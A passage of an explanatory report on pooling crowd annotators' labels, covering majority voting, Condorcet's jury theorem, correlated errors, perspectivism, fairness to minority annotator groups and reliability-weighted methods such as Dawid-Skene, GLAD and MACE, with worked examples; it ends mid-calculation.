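# Pooling crowd labels: majority voting and the methods that preserve different perspectives

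## What does it mean to pool crowd labels, and what can disagreement signify?

In crowd labelling, many people, often strangers hired online, each judge a small part of a large collection to produce data for machine learning. These people are called annotators, and each thing they label, such as a comment, an image or a pair of chatbot answers, is called an item. An annotator may make a mistake or see an item differently from others, so projects usually collect several labels per item and then combine them into one output, a step called aggregation. The most common method is the majority vote, which gives an item the label that most of its annotators chose. Developers train models on the pooled labels and score models against them, so any information lost in pooling is missing from everything they build later.

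### The label table

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) divides the work of labeling a dataset into four steps: a team collects the items, fixes the list of permitted labels, has annotators apply them, and aggregates the results. Before aggregation, the data form a table. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) puts 46 datasets into this form, with one row per text, one column per annotator, and a special value where an annotator did not label a text.

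Most cells usually hold that special value. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe an English sarcasm dataset in which 872 annotators supplied 31,984 labels for 7,036 items. A full table would have about six million cells, so only roughly 0.5% of them contain a label. Small datasets can be complete. In another from the same collection, the same four people labelled all 500 items. In a sparse table, two annotators may share few items or none, which makes them hard to compare, and each row's result depends on which few people happened to label it.

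Aggregation combines the labels in each row into a hard label, meaning a single class, or a soft label, meaning a probability for each class, usually the share of annotators who chose it. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 (none) to 6 (complete) and answered 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label is 0.5 for a rating of 1 and 0.25 each for 2 and 3. The hard label is 1, although only half the annotators chose it. In practice, people say "majority vote" even when the winning label has the most votes but not more than half.

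A majority vote sometimes has no winner. Four annotators scored how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a slightly positive score that none of them gave. A soft label keeps the split visible but doesn't show which annotator gave which answer.

### Mistakes, ambiguous items and different viewpoints

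When a row contains conflicting labels, there are three broad explanations, and a single row may involve more than one.

Disagreement may mean that an annotator made a mistake. For example, someone might click "toxic" on "Thanks, see you at noon" because the buttons are close together. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) classes misclicks and misread instructions as errors, which better training or a better interface can often reduce.

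Annotators may also disagree because an item is ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I will take this b*tch out", which could be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog. Two annotators with identical values could label it differently because they assume different contexts. The guidelines can also be incomplete. If they don't specify whether "Berlin" is a place or an organisation in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators have to guess. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) separates such cases from difficult ones, which an expert can resolve, whereas even an expert would not know what to do with an ambiguous item.

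The remaining possibility is that people hold different views. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers". Everyone understands the sentence, but people differ over whether a generation can be a target of hate speech, and more context won't resolve that disagreement. More than one explanation can also apply to the same sentence. Readers may disagree about whether "Wow, they are such a great community" is sarcastic, and those who agree that it is may still disagree about how bad that makes it.

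Other papers classify the causes of disagreement differently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts them into data, task and annotator. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on labelling projects to identify five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. It separates them because problems that look the same in the finished labels can need different fixes. Majority voting is a sensible way to correct a misclick, but it throws away information if the outvoted annotator spotted a second meaning, and if annotators disagree because their values differ, it settles the dispute in favour of the larger group.

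Mistakes do not seem to explain most disagreement between annotators, at least in some kinds of data. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis of two datasets in which annotators compared or rated chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a similar finding for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as researchers collected more labels, and noise alone could not explain it. It is harder to tell the causes apart in a particular dataset, a problem discussed in a later section.

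### Objective and subjective tasks

How to interpret a dissenting label depends heavily on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document as an example of an objective task. Only one number is right, so anyone who reports a different one has miscounted. On a subjective task, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic (abusive enough to spoil a discussion), careful, informed people can disagree without either being mistaken.

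Many tasks fall between these two kinds, and a single task can contain items of both. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of harmful content across eight countries. Views on sexually explicit language varied strongly between countries, while people in all eight judged support for mass murder very harmful.

The amount of disagreement is a poor guide to whether a task has a right answer or is a matter of taste. Cabitza and colleagues report a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them matched the majority in more than 89% of cases. Yet each patient either had the condition or did not, and the majority may have been wrong.

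The instructions annotators receive also affect how much they disagree. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Their average agreement was 73.9%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.20. Another group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78. The third group answered the criteria question with only a short definition and agreed no more than the first (72.5% and 0.15). Detailed rules can therefore remove most of the disagreement on a subject where opinions differ widely. But this agreement doesn't show that the rules capture what hatefulness is. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators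 can agree while all misreading a concept in the same way.

### Ten annotators and one comment

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which ten annotators judge whether one comment is toxic. Seven belong to viewpoint group A and three to viewpoint group B. A viewpoint group is a set of annotators who tend to label alike. The similarity may come from a shared background, or it may simply be a pattern in their past labels.

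| | Toxic | Not toxic | Share choosing "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (7 annotators) | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Group B (3 annotators) | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| All ten | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Majority vote gives the hard label "not toxic". The soft label is 0.4 toxic and 0.6 not toxic. Neither output shows that group B was unanimous, because four "toxic" labels scattered at random among the ten people would give the same results.

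All three explanations of disagreement are still possible. The lone dissenter in group A may have misclicked. The comment may contain a phrase that group B knows as a slur and group A takes literally. Or both groups may understand the comment but have different thresholds for calling it toxic.

Even if the comment does have one true label, a 6 to 4 vote is weak evidence for it. Ten tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about three times in four. The result also depends on who is recruited. If the project had hired five people from each group, and each group had called the comment toxic at the same rate as before, the expected count would be 5.7 toxic to 4.3 not toxic, and the hard label would probably flip. The expected vote is tied when group B makes up five twelfths of the pool, or about 42%, and any larger share favours "toxic". *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina,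 2026), a study of how people with different political identities rate the same images, raises the general concern that where judgement depends on social position, a single pooled label favours whichever group is most numerous among the annotators.

### Two kinds of fairness

That worry concerns fairness to annotator groups, meaning how far the pooled labels reflect each viewpoint group and not only the largest. Majority vote does badly by this standard in the example, because the output would be the same if group B had never taken part. Xu and Jurgens argue that deciding to pool is partly a moral choice, since a consensus label can erase minority views that reflect real differences in experience.

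Fairness to the people described is another matter. It asks whether the pooled labels treat items about different social groups alike, whoever did the labelling. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, which Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, apply to crowd labels. Let $S$ record which of two social groups an item is about, and let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the pooled label is "toxic". Then

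$$\text{gap} = \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0)\,\right|.$$

If 30% of comments about one group end up labeled "toxic" and 20% of comments about the other do, the gap is 10 percentage points. This measure is convenient for crowd labels because it doesn't require knowing the true answers. But Singer and colleagues prove that an annotator who treats otherwise identical items identically can still show a gap, because the items about the two groups may differ in other respects. For example, people may write nastier things about one group than about the other.

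Fairness to annotator groups can conflict with parity between the groups that the comments are about. Suppose there are 100 comments about migrants and 100 about pensioners. Annotators in group A call 20 comments in each set toxic. Those in group B agree about all of these but also call 30 more of the comments about migrants toxic. If group A has seven annotators and group B has three, majority vote follows group A and labels 20% of each set toxic, so there is no parity gap. If each group instead decides a random half of the comments, so that both influence the labels, the expected rates are 35% for comments about migrants and 20% for comments about pensioners. This is fairer to the annotator groups, but it widens the parity gap to 15 points. A project could close the gap by relabelling some comments about migrants as "not toxic", but the obvious candidates are the ones that only group B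 called toxic, and relabelling those would reduce group B's influence again.

If all the annotators share a prejudice, the pooled labels will represent them faithfully and still treat the people described unequally. In other cases, fairness to annotators and fairness to the people affected by the labels may improve together. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Giving Black annotators more influence over the labels for text in African American English would plausibly serve both them and the people who write in it.

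### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza and colleagues gave the name perspectivism to the view that dataset builders should stop treating disagreement as something to get rid of. They reject two assumptions behind the usual practice, that every item has exactly one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had criticised both assumptions in 2015. Perspectivism has a weaker and a stronger form.

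Under weak perspectivism, a project gathers many labels per item, ideally from varied annotators, and may then reduce them to one. It can do this by a weighted or unweighted vote, or even in a meeting where experts all state their views before someone sums up. Careful crowdsourcing projects already do something close to this. The approach makes sure that minority annotators are included but gives them no particular influence on the result. In the example of the ten annotators, group B would be in the pool, but the final label could still be "not toxic".

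Under strong perspectivism, the project keeps the labels unaggregated through training and evaluation. The simplest method is to copy each item once per label, so the example comment enters the training data ten times, four times as "toxic" and six times as "not toxic". Other methods train on soft labels or predict each annotator's label.

Cabitza and colleagues argue that their approach keeps minority views in the data, avoids presenting a majority's opinion as objective fact, and preserves information about borderline cases that a decision-maker could use. They also acknowledge that using several annotators per item is expensive, especially in fields such as medicine. Standard learning methods are designed for one label per item, and validating a model is harder without an agreed truth to check it against.

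Cabitza and colleagues also recommend the approach for seemingly objective fields, where the case is weaker. Sirotkina warns that strong perspectivism on a factual task can model noise as if it were perspective. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and until a project can do that, its unaggregated labels will preserve misclicks along with minority views.

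### Why many projects still need one label

Single labels persist partly out of habit. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) call collecting them a self-reinforcing convention and point out that a classifier already produces a probability for every class. According to Sirotkina, replacing the single label with the spread of annotators' answers requires changing one line of standard training code. Cost is a more substantial obstacle. Singh and colleagues concede that data with several labels per item are scarce and usually more expensive to collect.

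There are also reasons to pool labels besides habit and money. An objective task has one correct answer, and pooling is a reasonable way to look for it. On a subjective task, someone may still have to act, as when a moderator must either keep a comment or remove it. Xu, Santosh and Plank, who want disagreement preserved, accept that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable and compare the situation to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority and formally records the dissents. Likewise, a project that needs one decision per item can still keep the individual labels.

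Röttger and colleagues make a stronger case for uniformity. A social media company moderates under a written policy, and users can reasonably expect the same policy to apply to everyone. The company therefore wants annotators to apply its policy, not report their own beliefs. If the ten annotators were working under a detailed policy, their 6 to 4 split would mean that some of them had misapplied it or that it was unclear, and the remedy would be to retrain the annotators or redraft the policy. The dispute between groups A and B would then arise earlier, when the policy is written. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the people writing it can also disregard minority beliefs if those who hold them have no part in the drafting. But people can at least read a written policy, so those who disagree with it know what to challenge.

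## When is majority voting accurate, and whose labels does it discard?

The main mathematical argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them right. Every annotator picks the right answer with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. If $p$ is above one half, each extra pair of annotators makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the crowd grows. If $p$ is below one half, each extra pair makes it less likely to be right. For an odd number of annotators $n$, the probability of a correct majority is

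$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three (0.309), four (0.360) or all five (0.168) are right. Three such annotators would reach only 78.4%. The two extra annotators change the result only when the first three split 2 to 1 and both agree with the one who was outvoted. That corrects a wrong majority on 9.3% of items and overturns a right one on 4.0%. If annotators are right only 40% of the time, adding more of them lowers the majority's accuracy, from 31.7% with five to 15.4% with twenty-five.

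The 83.7% is an average over close and clear votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that an answer winning by $d$ votes is right as $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^d)$. For the same five annotators, a 5–0 result is right 98.6% of the time, but a 3–2 result only 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one person. About 44% of items would end 3–2, and the hard label doesn't show which ones. On these assumptions, the 6–4 vote on the example comment would be right 84.5% of the time. But the assumptions look doubtful there, since three of the four "toxic" labels came from a group that voted as a block.

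### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators share sources of error. They read the same words, often without the surrounding conversation, and if the missing context would have changed the answer, they tend to make the same mistake. Dietrich and List explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the truth itself is their latest common cause. Often the latest common cause is instead a shared body of evidence, which can mislead everyone.

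*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of how groups solve problems reliably, gives a formula for the cost. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two annotators' errors, then $n$ annotators produce a vote share only as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, five annotators count as about 3.6, and a thousand count as about ten.

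Correlation alone only slows the majority's approach to the truth, but items that most annotators get wrong limit its accuracy however large the crowd grows. *Odds Law* proves that, as the crowd grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches how often shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four fifths of comments but only 30% of the time on the rest, which contain a phrase that most of them misread. Each annotator is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right on only 78.6% of comments, compared with 83.7% if annotators were 70% accurate on every comment. Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with thirteen annotators and then falls back towards 80%, because larger crowds are more likely to mislabel the comments containing the misread phrase.

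This example shows one form of what *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) calls a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Annotators are usually right across all comments, but their errors are correlated. Their errors are independent among the comments with the misread phrase, where they are usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which some finite, possibly small, group is best.

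Researchers can measure how much correlated errors reduce accuracy when the right answers are known. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for a panel of language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It estimates each judge's pattern of errors on 1,000 items, separately for three levels of difficulty, and simulates 10,000 votes per item in which the judges err independently. The gap between simulated and actual accuracy is the accuracy lost to correlation beyond what shared difficulty explains. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

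Majority voting can improve accuracy even when votes are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers at city council meetings, combined three classifiers that all used the same underlying model. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone. These results concern models, and correlation among human annotators will vary by project.

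### A view that 30% of annotators hold

Now suppose the task is subjective, and 30% of a large pool of annotators sincerely consider a certain kind of comment toxic while 70% do not. A project draws five annotators at random for each comment. The minority's view wins if at least three of the five hold it, which happens 16.3% of the time (100% minus the 83.7% calculated above).

| Annotators per item | Right answer wins, if each annotator is right 70% of the time | Minority view wins, if 30% of the pool hold it |
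|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With a hundred annotators, the minority view wins about once in 100,000 items. Adding annotators therefore helps when an item has a right answer, but removes the minority view when it doesn't. A dataset with one label per comment represents the minority in proportion to its size, and collecting more labels and then taking a majority vote makes it less representative of the annotator pool. With only one label per comment, however, researchers can't tell a minority view from a mistake.

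In the ten-annotator example, 40% of the labels were "toxic". If a project drew five annotators from a large pool with the same mix, "toxic" would win 31.7% of the time, and with twenty-five it would win 15.4%. The votes alone don't show whether the extra annotators are correcting errors or suppressing group B's view.

### Which annotators and categories lose out

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares each annotator's labels with the majority labels on the same items, using Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected score. It covers eight yes-or-no tasks: hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For joy, the majority labels matched most annotators about equally well. But for disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, and for sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority.

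Some of these people may have been careless, so a low score doesn't prove that the vote discarded a viewpoint. The sentiment data also includes annotators' demographics, which allow a more direct test. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37 (p = 0.03), while differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group, so race is a weak predictor of how well the majority label represents an annotator. The test also appears to use about 2,390 observations, which is more than the number of annotators in the dataset, so the borderline p-value is hard to rely on.

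In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) call majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination and argue that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The arithmetic of voting supports a more conditional claim, because the view that wins depends on whom the project recruited.

The DICES dataset, for example, has more women than men among its 123 annotators, who each judged whether a chatbot had replied safely in 350 conversations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used it in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* to find which safety rules a majority vote drops. They described each conversation by its features, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot that changes the subject, and learned simple rules of the form "unsafe if these features occur together" from the majority labels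 within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot made kindly remarks about nature and moved on. A rule specific to Millennials marked this as unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

Oesterling and colleagues compared each group's rules with rules learned from the overall majority and found that most groups had some rules that flagged conversations the majority called safe. A model trained only on majority labels would get no information about those objections. Distinctive rules accounted for less of the disagreement among women, white annotators, Gen Z and college graduates. This is expected, since each is the largest group in its category and so has the most influence on the majority label.

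The method's rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so they miss cases where the majority objected and a smaller group saw no problem. Some annotators also misread the task and judged the user's message along with the chatbot's reply, so a few of the dropped rules may reflect mistakes. Because each group's rules come from a vote within the group, they leave out the views of members who disagreed.

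Majority voting can also make whole categories of label rarer. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit. Three annotators labelled each post, sorting sexist posts into eleven kinds. The study focused on five kinds that are subtle or especially harmful: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice, and support for mistreating individual women. These made up 10.88% of the labels under majority voting, 12.02% when an expert decided, and 26.13% when each post received the label that the fewest annotators had chosen.

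That last rule favours rare labels by design, so the expert's figure is a fairer comparison. Compared with the expert, majority voting finds about 10% fewer cases across the five categories and nearly 50% fewer threats (0.92% against 1.75%), but slightly more dehumanisation. In the paper's test data, however, threats have the same share under both rules, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

One plausible reason for such losses is that annotators could choose only one label per post, and most chose the slur when a post contained both a slur and something subtler. If each annotator independently notices the subtler problem 30% of the time, three annotators will produce a majority for it only 21.6% of the time. The outvoted annotator may share the others' values but have read the post more carefully.

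An expert who reviewed 100 disputed posts from this dataset judged 76% of the disagreements to be reasonable differences of opinion rather than noise. The figure was 69% in a second dataset, of tweets. The standard was lenient, since a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it. Pandya and colleagues warn that models trained on minority labels can label too many posts as sexist. In the second dataset, switching from majority to minority labels raised the share of sexist posts in the test labels by only 2.86 percentage points, but it raised the share that a language model predicted by about 20 points.

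### What a model loses when it sees only majority labels

Majority labels also hide how divided the annotators were, which matters even when viewpoint groups play no part. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a certain kind of comment toxic. With five annotators per item, the majority will label such comments "toxic" 83.7% of the time, and with twenty-five, 98.3%. A model that learns from these labels becomes poorly calibrated, because the probability it gives the majority label is higher than the share of annotators who would choose that label.

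Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculate what is lost by keeping only the majority label in an idealised case. All annotators apply the same straight boundary between two classes, but deviate from it more often on items close to the boundary. One model learns from all $m$ labels per item, and another learns only from the majority label. In the standard case, the variance of the estimated direction of the boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for the first model and $1/\sqrt{m}$ for the second. Going from one label per item to twenty-five therefore reduces the variance about 25-fold for the first model but only about fivefold for the second, ignoring constants. The second model is also overconfident, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$.

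Only items with uncertain labels help locate the boundary. After $m$ annotators vote, almost every item has a near-certain label, and only about one item in $\sqrt{m}$ still carries much information. The loss is largest when most items are easy and nearly disappears when annotators split almost evenly on most items.

If the model of how annotators err is wrong, for instance because it treats them as equally reliable when they aren't, the estimate that uses all the labels largely stops improving as $m$ grows. The estimate that uses majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pooling can be worthwhile when nobody can model the uncertainty correctly.

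They also tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph. The model that used all labels had lower error and better calibration. Error meant disagreement with the annotators' labels, so the test doesn't show which model was better at identifying birds. CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and the two approaches performed about equally, but using all the labels helped on the 441 images where at most 90% of annotators agreed.

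*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) derives worst-case error bounds and concludes that a model should learn from separate labels when errors are common or labels are few, and from pooled labels otherwise. Noise therefore increases the advantage of separate labels in this theory, whereas Cheng and colleagues find that noise reduces it. The two theories make different assumptions about errors. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, a split vote usefully shows that an item is close to the boundary. Wei and colleagues assume that annotators make errors at a fixed rate for each class, so a wrong label reveals nothing about the particular item.

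Experiments with simulated errors give this rule some support. On CIFAR-10, the photograph collection from which CIFAR-10H is drawn, Wei and colleagues found that separate labels did better when errors were common or labels were few, and pooled labels did better otherwise. Separate labels also did consistently better on two small datasets with six and ten classes, but pooled labels tended to do better on a pair of datasets with only two classes. With labels from real people, separate labels showed no clear advantage. On images with three labels each, about 18% of them wrong, separate labels gave 89.77% accuracy and majority labels 89.52%. Wei and colleagues misread their significance test and count this as a win for separate labels, but the p-value was 0.71, so the result is a tie. On CIFAR-10H, where fewer labels are wrong, majority labels were significantly better. With 49 labels per image,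 a standard model reached 81.66% with majority labels and 80.81% with separate ones.

### The case for majority voting

Majority voting requires almost no computation, and anyone can check a label by counting the votes. It can also reach the theoretical minimum error, under conditions that Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) characterise in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*. In the simplest case, two answers are equally likely beforehand and all annotators are independent and equally accurate. No one's vote then deserves more weight than anyone else's, so counting votes uses all the available evidence.

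Majority voting can work well even when annotators differ in skill. Singer and colleagues build on a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, the majority's error rate still falls exponentially as annotators are added. Whether bias against the people described in the items also falls is a separate question, covered in a later section.

A majority vote also has no parameters to estimate. More elaborate rules require an estimate of each annotator's reliability, often from little data. In the sarcasm dataset described earlier, each annotator supplied about 37 labels on average. Even if the right answers were known, an estimate of 70% accuracy from 37 labels would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

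Wei and colleagues compared majority voting with a method that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each annotator's weight. They found no significant difference on CIFAR-10H. On a small simulated dataset with three labels per item, each wrong 20% of the time, models reached 69.00% accuracy with majority labels and 58.75% with weighted ones. The simulated annotators were all equally reliable, so weighting them could not help. These tasks also have right answers. When a subjective task uses majority labels as its answer key, majority voting has a built-in advantage, which a later section examines.

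Majority voting is easiest to beat when annotators differ greatly in skill and a project can identify the better ones. Suppose five annotators label independently, one of them right 95% of the time and the other four right 60% of the time. The majority is right 80.4% of the time, while using only the best annotator's labels would give 95% accuracy.

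## What happens to minority views when annotators are weighted by estimated reliability?

Majority voting counts a careful expert and a careless guesser equally. Reliability weighting instead counts an annotator's label for more or less according to an estimate of how often that annotator is right. Suppose a project knew that an annotator was right with probability $p$, that the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, and that annotators made errors independently. The most accurate rule would then be a weighted vote in which this annotator's vote has the weight

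$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The rule, which Singer and colleagues trace to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush, adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say "toxic" about a toxic comment as about a harmless one, so their vote multiplies the odds of "toxic" by nine. If the votes are independent, each one multiplies the odds in turn, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

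| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one vote | +2.94 | +2.20 | +0.85 | +0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |

In the earlier example of one annotator at 95% accuracy and four at 60%, the best annotator's weight of 2.94 exceeds the other four's combined 1.62, so the weighted vote always follows the best annotator. A minority can win under this rule, as when three annotators at 95% outvote seven at 70% by 8.83 to 5.93.

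A vote from someone who is right half the time carries no information and gets no weight. Below 50% accuracy the weight is negative, so a vote for "toxic" counts as evidence for "not toxic". This makes sense for an annotator who has confused the two buttons, but much less for one who understood the task and disagrees with most of the others. Whether both get the same treatment depends on how a project estimates accuracy.

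### The Dawid–Skene model

A project with expert answers for some items can simply count how often each annotator matches them. Most projects have no such answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published what became the standard method for this situation, which estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table giving, for each true class, the probability that the annotator reports each label. This captures more than a single accuracy figure, since one annotator may miss toxic comments while another raises false alarms. The method works as follows:

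1. Start from the votes, giving each item the majority label or the vote shares as provisional label probabilities.
2. Treat those labels as true. For each annotator, count how often they reported each label on items of each class, which gives a confusion matrix. Also count how common each class is.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the label probabilities of every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

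In step 3, the probability that item $j$ belongs to class $k$ is

$$q_j(k) \propto \rho_k \prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{k,\,x_{ij}},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the estimated share of items in class $k$, $x_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gave the item, and $\pi^{(i)}_{k,x_{ij}}$ is the estimated probability that this annotator gives that label to an item of class $k$. Statisticians call the alternation between steps 2 and 3 the expectation–maximisation algorithm.

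This procedure uses only the votes, so "accuracy" means agreement with a consensus that the annotators themselves produced. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that some related models fit the same votes equally well if every label and every annotator's ability are reversed. Starting from the majority vote steers the estimates towards the version in which most people are right. They consider the remaining risk negligible, because a reversal would probably require more than half the labels to be wrong. That is a fair assumption when the task has right answers, but on a subjective task, starting from the majority vote makes the larger group's view the standard for assessing every annotator.

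Suppose the ten annotators from the running example label a large set of comments. Both groups consider 20% of the comments toxic and 50% harmless, and only group B considers the remaining 30% toxic. Every annotator reports their own group's view 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time. Because group A has seven of the ten annotators, the estimated true labels settle close to its view, and the model arrives at roughly these figures:

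| | Says "toxic" when the estimated label is "toxic" | Says "toxic" when the estimated label is "not toxic" | Weight of a "toxic" vote | Weight of a "not toxic" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Group B | 90% | 40% | 0.81 | 1.79 |

The members of group B are exactly as careful as those of group A, but the model estimates that they wrongly label 40% of harmless comments "toxic". Their "toxic" votes lose almost two thirds of their weight, while their "not toxic" votes lose less than a fifth, so the model discounts group B mainly where it disagrees with group A. In the example comment, six members of group A voted "not toxic" and all of group B voted "toxic". The model's estimated probability of "not toxic" is over 99.99%, although that label received only 60% of the votes.

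Group B's votes still count toward the labels its members chose here, because they say "toxic" more often about comments that the model labels toxic. If the project collected mostly contested comments, group B might agree with the consensus only 40% of the time. With a single accuracy figure per annotator, each of its votes would then have a weight of −0.41, and its three "toxic" votes would add 1.22 to the log-odds of "not toxic". The model would assign a higher probability to "not toxic" than if group B had never seen the comment.

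Wullschleger and colleagues acknowledge that ability estimates could be biased against annotators with valid minority views. *ARTICLE* (2024), a study of how to judge annotators on subjective tasks, gives the example of annotators from two countries at war, who may give drastically different answers to "who is winning?" Judging them by their distance from the crowd can silence one side. The paper proposes checking whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another, as group B's would be.

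The loss is larger if a project dismisses annotators for low reliability scores, because their views are then missing from all later items too. Detailed guidelines also raised agreement when Röttger and colleagues tested them, so Munir and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels. But removing dissenters is often cheaper than writing better guidelines, and it improves the same score.

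### Allowing for difficult items and guessing

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds item difficulty. The probability that annotator $r$ labels item $i$ correctly is $\sigma(\alpha_r\beta_i)$, where $\alpha_r$ is the annotator's ability, $\beta_i$ is larger for easier items, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The weight of a vote is then $\alpha_r\beta_i$. An annotator with ability 2.2 is right 90% of the time on an item with $\beta_i=1$, but 63% of the time on a hard item with $\beta_i=0.25$. If all ten annotators had that ability, a 6–4 vote on the hard item would give the winning label a probability of 75%.

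GLAD tends to estimate that a comment is difficult when annotators are divided on it, so it can leave more doubt about the label than Dawid–Skene does. But it attributes the disagreement to difficulty even when the annotators all found the comment easy and simply disagreed. GLAD also has only one ability score per annotator. As Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, this forces an annotator to be equally accurate on both classes, and a negative score means that the annotator is wrong more often than right. GLAD can therefore count a dissenting group's votes as evidence for the opposite label.

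MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the item and guesses, with a personal preference for some labels. A guess carries no information about the item, so a vote's weight can fall to zero but never below it. Describing an annotator as guessing can still be quite wrong. In the example above, MACE would fit group B's answers by estimating that its members guess half the time and that 80% of their guesses are "toxic". With only two labels, this gives exactly the same vote weights as the confusion matrix.

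### How a close vote becomes near certainty

Reliability weighting also changes the meaning of the output, even if it treats every annotator the same. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, work through a case that matches the ten-annotator example. If the model estimates that all ten annotators are 90% accurate and both labels are equally likely beforehand, a 6–4 vote for "not toxic" gives

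$$\frac{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4}{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4 + 0.9^4 \times 0.1^6} \approx 0.988.$$

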